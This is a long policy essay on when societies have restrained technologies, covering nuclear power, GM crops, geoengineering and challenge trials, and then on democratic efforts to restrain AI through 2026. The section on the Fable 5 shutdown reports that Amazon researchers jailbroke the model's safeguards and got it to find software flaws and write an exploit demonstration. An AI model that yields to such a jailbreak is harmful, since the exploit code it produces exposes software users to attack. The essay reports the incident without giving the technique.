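Matthijs Maas's list of about 160 possible cases of restraint covers many more cases in much less depth. It includes technologies that nobody thought of for centuries, projects that officials cancelled after quarrelling among themselves, and weapons that governments gave up because of treaties. In the essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries considered or began, most of which they abandoned. Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than rational self-interest would predict.

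Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, asked "Have We Ever Said No?", a question from a book by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman. Suleyman had looked mainly at general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the printing press, and concluded that they nearly always spread. Harrison thinks this is the wrong comparison, because individual tinkerers developed many of those technologies without an arms race or a multinational company behind them. Harrison looked instead for technologies with strong commercial or military backing that had met organised protest, and estimated how much the protests had raised the probability of restraint:

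| Outcome | Estimated effect of protests, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cancellation of a Harvard geoengineering test | 30 to 60 |
| Europe's halt on approving genetically modified (GM) crops | 30 to 50 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out from 2011 | 10 to 30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer | 5 to 25 |
| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons | 1 to 15 |

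Harrison, who had taken part in AI protests, made these guesses after a few hours of reading about each case. Some details are wrong, such as the claim that Italy never introduced nuclear power, when in fact it ran four plants.

A reader, Jobst Heitzig, pointed out that the original definition of the effect was also faulty. Harrison had subtracted the probability of restraint without protests from 100 per cent, which assumes that the protests made restraint certain. If the probability was 60 per cent without protests and 70 per cent with them, this method gives an effect of 40 percentage points when the true effect is 10. Harrison then corrected the definition.

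### Geoengineering and challenge trials

The most discussed form of geoengineering would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. In the AI Impacts case study, Heninger estimates that this would directly cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring worldwide benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. But a large country acting alone would gain only about $10 billion a year beyond what it gains from its existing climate policies. A coastal city could build sea walls for the same money or less, and an oil company would risk a backlash for a marginal gain.

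No country has tried solar geoengineering, and Heninger thinks this is mainly because opponents have prevented the experiments that would show whether it is safe. In 2021, Harvard researchers planned to test a balloon in northern Sweden without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people, and several environmental groups objected, and the project's advisory committee suspended the flight about a month later. It is less clear whether opposition ended SPICE, a British project that researchers cancelled in 2012. Activists had opposed it, but the lead scientist attributed the cancellation to a conflict of interest over a patent.

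Restraint on geoengineering may be weakening. More than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik in October 2026 (Heatmap News, *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026). A start-up called Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and hopes to sell them to governments (Young, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, 2026). *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) describes governments and companies as increasingly looking for a strategic edge. The United Nations Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on reflecting sunlight and adopted neither.

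Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have banned geoengineering. Legislators in 29 US states introduced 70 bills to ban it in the latest session, but only one passed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*. The federation opposes the bans and blames them largely on the false belief that aircraft are already spraying chemicals on people. It also notes that nobody in Florida was doing what the state banned, so these laws would fail the test of demand.

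In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. AI Impacts estimates that not running such trials for covid vaccines cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and led to between 100,000 and a million deaths. A study cited in the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* estimated that challenge trials would have brought approval forward by one to eight months and saved 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life. If each person who died lost about ten years of life, that is 72,000 to 576,000 deaths, a little below the AI Impacts range.

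The true figure depends heavily on how fast researchers could have set up a trial and how fast the virus was spreading. *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates* (Berry, Berry and colleagues, 2020) simulated 756 combinations of assumptions to find the best design for each.

Korzekwa counts at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, and Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery* describes them as standard practice for diseases such as malaria and dengue. Heninger's claim elsewhere that regulators have reduced them to "almost non-existence" is therefore too strong. Ethics committees seem to have restrained only the use of these trials for a new disease without a reliable treatment.

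### Eight conditions

No researcher has published an agreed list of conditions for restraint, but the collections and the four histories suggest eight.

Restraint is easier when the gains from a technology are spread thinly or hard to capture. A company or government will put up with lawsuits and angry voters only if it expects to collect enough of the benefit itself. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars to the world, but until recently no company had a plausible way to charge for it.

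Restraint is also easier when there is an acceptable substitute. CFCs were useful in refrigerators and spray cans, but by the mid-1980s the chemical company DuPont expected to make money from alternatives, so it supported the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited CFCs. Harrison cites estimates that the treaty would have brought the United States about $3.5 trillion in benefits for $21 billion in costs even if no other country had joined.

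A third condition is that the work takes place at a few visible sites that need permits. Officials can see a reactor being built, and each permit gives someone a chance to refuse. Small projects are harder to stop. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released less than ten grams of sulphur per flight from balloons in Mexico, and the Mexican government banned such experiments only afterwards. However, a project large enough to change the climate would be hard to hide. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

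Agreement among experts matters most early on, when few other people understand the technology. Politicians, funding agencies and the public usually defer to what they take to be the official scientific view. But the experts in a small field can change their minds quickly. Scientists published one or two papers a year on geoengineering until 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen argued for studying it. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year.

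A memorable accident or scandal gives opponents of a technology a well-known example to cite. People still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, when they argue about medical experiments. Korzekwa is unsure whether such events cause restraint or just provide good arguments for people who already wanted it. They don't seem to be necessary for restraint, since Europe turned against GM crops without a GM crop disaster.

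Restraint is also more likely when regulators take the blame for harm but not for delay. A trial with a 95 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 5 per cent chance of killing 100 people would save a net 945 lives on average. But an official who gets no credit for the lives saved and all the blame for the deaths will refuse permission. Korzekwa is unsure whether anyone designed the system to work this way. An agency that also has to promote the industry it regulates, as the Atomic Energy Commission did, faces the opposite pressure.

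Restraint is easier when foreign rivalry is weak, because a country gives up less when nobody can use the technology against it. A strong rival is not a reason to build a weapon that would not make a country safer, and some countries have held back despite a dangerous neighbour. Sweden was able to build nuclear weapons by the late 1950s but formally gave up the idea in 1968, although the Soviet Union had thousands of them. Its leaders thought that a small arsenal would deter little and might draw the country into a war, and they wanted the money for the welfare state.

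The final condition is that developing the technology depends on deploying it, as with reactors. Limiting sales then also slows improvement, in the loop that AI Impacts described. Geoengineering might be an example, since after six decades of research nobody knows whether people could use it responsibly. But Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, attributes this to a lack of coordination among researchers and funders. Gruener belongs to the field and was announcing a plan to organise it, so may favour this explanation, but poor coordination could have slowed progress even if nobody had opposed the technology.

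Korzekwa puts even more weight on social norms than on any of these. A pharmaceutical company that defied the regulator and infected volunteers would lose its standing in medicine, whatever the fine. Listing norms as a separate condition would be odd, though, because a strong norm against using a technology is already close to restraint. The eight conditions help explain where such norms come from and why they last.

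### The four technologies compared

The table shows roughly how far each technology met the conditions when people restrained it. For recombinant DNA, it describes the 1974 pause.

| | Nuclear power | Recombinant DNA | Reproductive cloning | Germline editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains thinly spread or hard to capture | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Acceptable substitutes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
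| Few, visible sites that need permits | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Expert agreement | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for now |
| Memorable accident or scandal | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Regulators blamed for harm, not delay | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Weak foreign rivalry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, so far |
| Development depends on deployment | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |

Several entries are open to dispute. Utilities ordered dozens of reactors, so they evidently expected to capture some of the gains, but everyone would have benefited from the cleaner air. Most customers found coal and gas acceptable substitutes, but coal was not acceptable to anyone who took the deaths from its smoke into account.

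Accidents account for only some of the decisions against nuclear power. American utilities stopped ordering reactors, and Austrians voted against theirs, before the Three Mile Island accident. The later votes and decisions in Italy and Germany followed accidents. In germline editing, the birth of edited children in China caused a scandal that led to new laws, but nobody has shown that the children were injured.

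The National Institutes of Health is marked "partly" because it both funded and regulated recombinant DNA research, so delay was a loss to the agency too. The entries on sites reflect that Britain licenses every fertility clinic, while many other countries do not. Cloning and editing are marked "partly" in the last row because scientists can improve both methods in animals or laboratory embryos, but cannot learn how healthy the children will be without a birth.

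Nuclear power and reproductive cloning met the most conditions, and restraint on both has lasted for decades. Recombinant DNA met the fewest, and the pause in that research lasted seven months. This is only weak evidence that the conditions matter, because the scientists who called for the pause in 1974 never meant it to last long.

Weak rivalry is the only one of the eight conditions that all four cases clearly met. It may be essential to restraint, or the pattern may be a coincidence. If each entry were a yes or no decided by a coin toss, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one condition held in all four cases (1 − (15/16)⁸). Since none of the four cases involved a strong rival, they don't show what happens when there is one.

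### What the collections leave out

Another of Maas's reasons for thinking that historians underestimate restraint is that an abandoned project often leaves little behind except papers in an archive. People remember the weapons that governments failed to control. One reader of Harrison's study suggested that successful protests are overlooked in the same way, because a campaign that wins quickly is soon forgotten, while one that fails may go on for years.

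Looking only for successes creates the opposite bias. Suppose 200 technologies frightened the public and governments restrained 20 of them. A researcher who studies only those 20 might find that 15 had a memorable accident and conclude that accidents lead to restraint. But if 135 of the other 180 also had memorable accidents, governments restrained 10 per cent of the technologies with accidents (15 of 150) and 10 per cent of those without (5 of 50), so accidents made no difference. All three collections have this problem, because their organisers set out to find technologies that people had held back.

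The two biases work in opposite directions, but nobody knows the size of either, so we can't assume they cancel out. Missing records mainly affect estimates of how often restraint happens. Leaving out failures is worse for a list of conditions, because a condition explains restraint only if it is less common where restraint failed.

Many entries also fail to qualify as restraint because of the motive for stopping. In the 1960s the United States studied using nuclear explosions to dig harbours and canals. AI Impacts lists this as a plausible case of resisted temptation, but Harrison set it aside because the government dropped it mostly because it lacked commercial promise and its costs were rising. Harrison also set aside the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner that lost its federal funding in 1971, because technical problems and expense may have mattered more than the protests.

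The collections sometimes disagree about what happened. Maas attributes the end of Excalibur, an American plan to shoot down missiles with lasers powered by nuclear explosions, to concerns about risk and treaties, but Heninger says it turned out to be infeasible. Maas's view that treaties ended American weather control in Vietnam is also doubtful. Publicity is the better explanation, because by Harrison's account the military stopped it in 1972, two days after a journalist exposed it, and the treaty against such methods dates from 1977.

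### Two cases in which democracies went ahead

The decision to build the hydrogen bomb is probably the clearest case of a democracy considering restraint and rejecting it. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists and officials wanted a crash programme to build a weapon that could be a thousand times as powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, and all eight who attended the October meeting opposed the programme. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it.

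The commissioners then voted three to two against the programme, but the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, the military leadership and influential members of Congress supported it. On 31 January 1950, President Truman announced that the work would go ahead. He had reportedly asked his advisers whether the Soviets could build the bomb and decided within minutes. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952.

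Most of the eight conditions were missing. The experts disagreed, no builder needed a licence, and the government that made the decision would also own the weapon. The main missing condition was weak rivalry. A substitute was available, since the advisers recommended more and better atomic bombs, but Truman did not consider this enough. The physicist Herbert York, who had worked on the bomb, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited, because its atomic arsenal was far larger and it could have caught up quickly after a Soviet test. If York was right, the belief that a rival might get ahead was enough to prevent restraint, even though the danger was small.

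Power over this decision was also unusually concentrated for a democracy. The debate was mostly secret, and the president could overrule both the scientists and the commission. Opponents had no equivalent of the hearings and lawsuits that later delayed reactors.

GM crops make a better comparison, because European democracies restrained them and the United States did not. Companies were ready to sell them on both sides of the Atlantic in the mid-1990s. European governments stopped approving new ones in the late 1990s, and farmers there now grow about 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. American regulators had decided in 1992 that most foods from GM crops needed no special approval. Activists campaigned for stricter rules, but voters in Oregon and California rejected even compulsory labels.

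Europe and the United States had the same genetic modification technology and scientific evidence, so neither can explain why Europe was more restrained. Mad cow disease had recently damaged Europeans' trust in food regulators, although it had nothing to do with genetic modification. National governments also took part in European approvals, and green parties belonged to the governing coalitions in France and Germany. In the United States, federal agencies made the decisions and mostly saw no reason for delay. The United States therefore lacked both a memorable scandal and officials who expected to be blamed for approving the technology.

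Europe still imports large amounts of GM animal feed, so its restraint applies mainly to growing the crops. Even so, the comparison shows that an industry can lose despite heavy lobbying. By Harrison's figures, biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States alone between 1998 and 2003.

### Whether ordinary institutions can sustain a long pause

In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger argues that an important technology could be stopped for decades without a catastrophe or a world government. After 1978, no American company started and finished a new nuclear reactor until 2023. (One reactor completed in 2016 does not count, because work on it began in 1973.) During that time an ordinary agency kept tightening its rules, and the rest of the economy continued to grow. Someone in 1978 who learned how long the gap would last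 might have predicted a nuclear war or a police state.

Heninger thinks national rules can slow a technology worldwide because most new ideas in any industry come from a few cities. If regulation breaks up such a cluster of firms and researchers, it rarely re-forms in another country. France, South Korea and China kept building nuclear reactors, for example, but by Heninger's account they mostly used types developed before 1970. Copying a working technology is much easier than inventing one, so Heninger expects rules to be better at preventing inventions than at stopping their spread.

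Heninger concludes from such cases that existing institutions can sustain pauses of about 50 years. That may be an overestimate. American reactor orders did halt, but hardly anyone was trying to test geoengineering for much of the past 50 years, and scientists never stopped running challenge trials. Restraint on biological weapons, another of Heninger's examples, had a major failure, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them and kept making them.

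Matthew Barnett had argued the other side in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). Barnett accepted that restraint is possible, giving a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would restrict advanced AI for more than ten years, but doubted that it could be kept up for longer. Any country that broke an agreement to restrict AI could become enormously rich, and governments have failed to eliminate even tax havens, where the reward for defecting is much smaller.

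Falling costs would make this worse. The price of computing has halved every two to three years. If a ban made computer hardware 11 times as expensive, the same rate of decline would cancel the increase in about seven to ten years. Barnett also cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given result in image recognition every nine months. If both trends held for AI generally, they would undo the ban's effect in about two years. Barnett concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. Nora Belrose similarly argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a global pause is unlikely to work, and that enforcing one would bring an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny.

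Heninger replies that a long pause would drive money and talent into other industries, so the methods would improve more slowly. Reactors are evidence for this, since they became more expensive as Americans stopped building them. But the argument depends on the pause covering the places where most of the progress happens. If a major country refused to join, its researchers would keep lowering the cost for everyone.

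Heninger thinks countries that ignore international norms rarely attract the best innovators. Russia and China approved covid vaccines before Western countries did, and Heninger says these vaccines worked less well than Western ones. The evidence is mixed. The published trial of Russia's Sputnik V reported an efficacy of about 92 per cent, close to that of the best Western vaccines, but outside scientists questioned the data.

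Two further objections concern trust and timing. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that states won't pause if they cannot check that their rivals have paused too. Heninger's civilian examples offer little evidence on this, because no country needed to inspect a neighbour's power stations before giving up its own. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it, and may not recognise the point of no return. American regulators had decades to tighten the rules on reactors, but gradual regulation only works if the technology is still controllable when the rules take effect.

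Heninger admits that there is much less evidence about a pause of 1,000 years, but doubts that a police state would last any longer than ordinary regulation. Any institution lasts only if the next generation is persuaded to keep it. Nuclear power shows how uncertain this is even over a few decades. Austria has kept its ban for 48 years, but Sweden allowed new reactors 30 years after voting to phase out nuclear power, and Belgium repealed its ban after 22 years.

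## How democracies have tried to restrain AI so far

Attempts to restrain AI have taken four forms. Scientists and company leaders have asked developers to slow down, but these requests delayed nothing. Officials have delayed a few models, usually for weeks. Legislatures have passed laws that mostly require companies to publish and report information. Local governments have refused permission for data centres.

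### Requests to slow down or stop

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked them to agree on safety rules during the pause, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who had founded his own AI company, xAI, that same month. No leading developer paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

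The letter resembled the 1974 appeal on recombinant DNA, but few of the people who signed it in 2023 had any control over the training of a leading model. Berg's group included the scientists who had developed gene splicing, so they could carry out much of the pause by stopping their own work. Two months after the letter, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but didn't ask them to stop anything.

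In October 2025 the institute tried again, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Like the appeal against mirror life, the call had no end date and put the burden of proof on developers. The American Enterprise Institute objected that a pause by one country would give China an enormous advantage. As Roussel and colleagues recount, it pointed out that shortly after the call was published, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

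By Berkowitz's count, the leading laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026, just after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of the danger to humanity. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that any of these companies could in theory have slowed down alone at any time. The companies instead proposed slowing down together, with some government help, because each feared losing ground, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. But OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

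Dario Amodei proposed the most detailed plan. According to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), he wanted the leading companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to this. Amodei also wanted democratic governments to help companies coordinate, and then to seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety requirements, but some other technology leaders objected to the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

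Outside evaluators may discover that a company is cutting corners, which would make an agreement to slow down easier to trust. But giving them access does not by itself slow AI development. Every part of the plan that would cause delay depended on other companies or on governments.

### Models that officials held up

Italy's government was the first to take a leading AI product away from its users. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored access four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data. In 2024 Ireland's regulator asked Meta not to train its models on Europeans' posts, and Meta kept its AI assistant out of the European Union until March 2025. Both regulators used privacy law, and neither decision affected the rest of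 the world.

The American government took a more drastic step in June 2026. It had become worried in April, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In late May the White House called off the signing of an executive order on such models, to which it had invited the heads of the main AI companies. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that President Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June.

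Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a secret test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". In the same period, agencies were to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order stated that nothing in the section containing these measures authorised a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

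On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access to both for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch both models off for all its customers.

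The government used export controls, which normally stop companies from selling sensitive goods abroad. The law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that the rule could reach any business whose foreign staff used the models indirectly, for instance through an internal tool that sends questions to a model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so the order about foreigners led to a shutdown for all users.

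A report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, prompted the shutdown. The researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the shutdown protected nobody from this particular attack. Anthropic is an interested party, but the letter it received gave no details of the government's concern.

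Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and quick warnings about jailbreaks. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a 19-day absence.

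By then OpenAI was in a similar position, because two White House offices had asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) puts the number of approved companies at around 20. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The administration then cleared a wider launch, and everyone else got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the first group.

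### From a voluntary framework to a licence

Critics from different political camps concluded that the United States now had an AI licensing system that no law had created. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that events had confirmed an earlier prediction that the June order would amount to involuntary preapproval. Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress made the same case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argued that OpenAI agreed to a "voluntary" limit two weeks after watching the government switch off a competitor's product, and could guess what might happen if it refused.

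Just Security, a website on national security law, had argued that courts would quickly stop any attempt to require permits without authority from Congress. This is probably right, but the administration didn't need to require them. Export controls have their own statute, and when a company agrees to a request, there is no order for a judge to strike down.

The framework met its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*), and the two sides reached an agreement in September. But by early November the administration had declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information (*Trump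 Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

In an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) listed basic things the public still did not know, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether participating companies may still share their models with foreign governments. The last question matters to allies such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its release.

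Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the episode passes the test of motive. The administration said it was worried about security, and the request to OpenAI suggests that it wasn't targeting only Anthropic. But since February the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court over whether to label it a risk to the military's supply chain. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says it is unclear whether the government feared the model or wanted to crush a company it disliked. Conner thinks another administration might legitimately have done the same, but worries that a president could use such a power to favour an ally's company or to give one political party early access before an election.

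Conner wants Congress to replace the arrangement with a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure and court review. Members have introduced two bills on the subject, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as it does so under a clear and fair law.

The June decisions took effect quickly but restrained only deployment. A few officials could remove an AI model in an evening because power over the decision was concentrated, whereas American regulators needed years of hearings and lawsuits to slow down nuclear power. But delaying a model's release does not necessarily slow development. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and the government takes 30 days to test each one. Customers get every model a month late, but they still get three a year, because the company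 works on the next model during the tests. Reviews would slow the company down only if they took so long that models piled up, or if the lost sales left it with less money for research.

The episode is still evidence against the view that rivalry makes any delay impossible. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the limits could slow American innovation and give Chinese companies a victory. The administration shared this worry about China but imposed the limits anyway.

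### Laws that add duties without delay

American states have been much more active on AI than Congress. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, almost twice as many as the year before. Almost 150 of the 2025 bills became law. The paper also criticizes the use of "AI legislation" as a label for all of these bills, since they deal with problems as different as deepfakes, biased hiring software and rogue AI. Only a handful of the bills concern the most capable models.

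The first was California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It applies most strictly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and protect employees who raise concerns. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

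New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois passed its own version, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. California comes closest to blocking releases by requiring companies to follow their own frameworks. If a company's framework rules out releasing a model that can help people make biological weapons, releasing one breaks the law. But the company can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days. The fines are also small. California can charge up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3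 million for later ones. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005 per cent of that.

Legislators in California and New York had tried to go further. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and forbidden them to release any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after OpenAI, Google and Meta objected. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a similar ban on unsafe releases, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. In both states the legislature, but not the governor, was willing to give the law some power to stop a model. Tsebelis's model would predict this result, since a new law can go only as far as the least enthusiastic veto player will accept.

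The European Union's AI Act includes a power to take AI models off the market. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document how they train them, and those with the largest models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. The Commission has apparently not yet withdrawn a model.

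The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan, were due to apply in August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the European Parliament and member governments agreed to move the date to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The reasons included late technical standards and industry complaints about the burden. Bans on a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, have applied since February 2025.

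### Attempts to override the states

The American AI industry's main complaint about state laws is that 50 different sets of rules would be expensive to follow. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill, by 215 votes to 214, that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. This moratorium on regulation was the first AI-related moratorium to pass either house of Congress. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1, after governors and attorneys general of both parties had objected. Supporters tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill that December.

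Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told other agencies to look for ways to withhold federal money, including broadband grants, from states with laws they considered too burdensome. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relies on persuading judges or deterring legislators. Illinois still passed its law seven months after the order. In March 2026 the White House also asked Congress for a national law to replace the state ones, but New York was still registering developers under the RAISE Act that November.

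States can still restrict AI because the veto points that Fukuyama criticizes have so far made it as hard to pass a federal law forbidding state restrictions as to pass a federal law restricting AI.

### Limits on data centres

Developers train and run their models in data centres, huge buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity and often water. Data centres are easier to stop than software because a company needs land, a building permit and a grid connection to build one. According to Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, opponents helped to block $18 billion of American data centre projects and delay another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025.

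Most limits come from councils using their ordinary powers over land. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data-centre applications for a year. The same month, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing a proposed data-centre site; annexation would have given the project access to city water. The developer switched to a design that used less water and continued the project outside the city limits.

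In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium on large data centres, lasting until late 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, partly because it made no exception for a project planned at a former paper mill in a town that needed the jobs. In March Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a national moratorium, but their bill had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

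Ireland has gone further than any of these places. From around the end of 2021, its grid operator refused to connect new data centres near Dublin because existing ones were using so much electricity that it feared blackouts. This de facto moratorium lasted about four years. In December 2025 the energy regulator replaced it with a rule that new data centres must provide enough generating capacity to match their demand.

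A local refusal works well for the people who live nearby but does little to slow AI as a whole, because a developer needs only one willing town. If a company considers sites in 20 towns and each town has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one accepts is still 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰). Residents also tend to object to electricity bills, water use and noise rather than to AI itself. But as with nuclear power, people can raise an industry's costs without sharing a motive, and if enough places refuse, companies will have to build farther away or wait longer for power.

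### What voters say

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI development to slow down, although the size of the majority depends on the question. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent wanted it as fast as possible. Roussel and colleagues say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports this finding. But the institute campaigns for a ban, and its question did not mention any downside to waiting. The 64 per cent could also include both people who expect proof of safety next year and people who think it will never come.

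Gallup asked a better question in spring 2025 because it offered a choice. It asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent preferred the rules and 9 per cent preferred speed. But "rules" could mean anything from a privacy notice to a ban, and the question didn't mention China.

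People feel more strongly about what companies build near them. When Gallup polled about 1,000 adults in March 2026, 71 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53 per cent who opposed a nuclear power plant there.

These opinions have had less influence than their popularity would suggest, because few people vote on them. Each month Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and throughout 2025 about 1 per cent or fewer named AI or other technology. Far more named the cost of living, immigration or the government. The hacking incidents and shutdowns of 2026 may have raised AI's ranking since. But in 2025 a politician could ignore the 80 per cent with little risk, while a councillor who approved an unpopular data centre could lose the next election over it.

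### The opposition

Companies and investors who oppose restrictions have more at stake than most voters, so they spend more on politics. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own funds to support candidates friendly to AI. But the industry is divided, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

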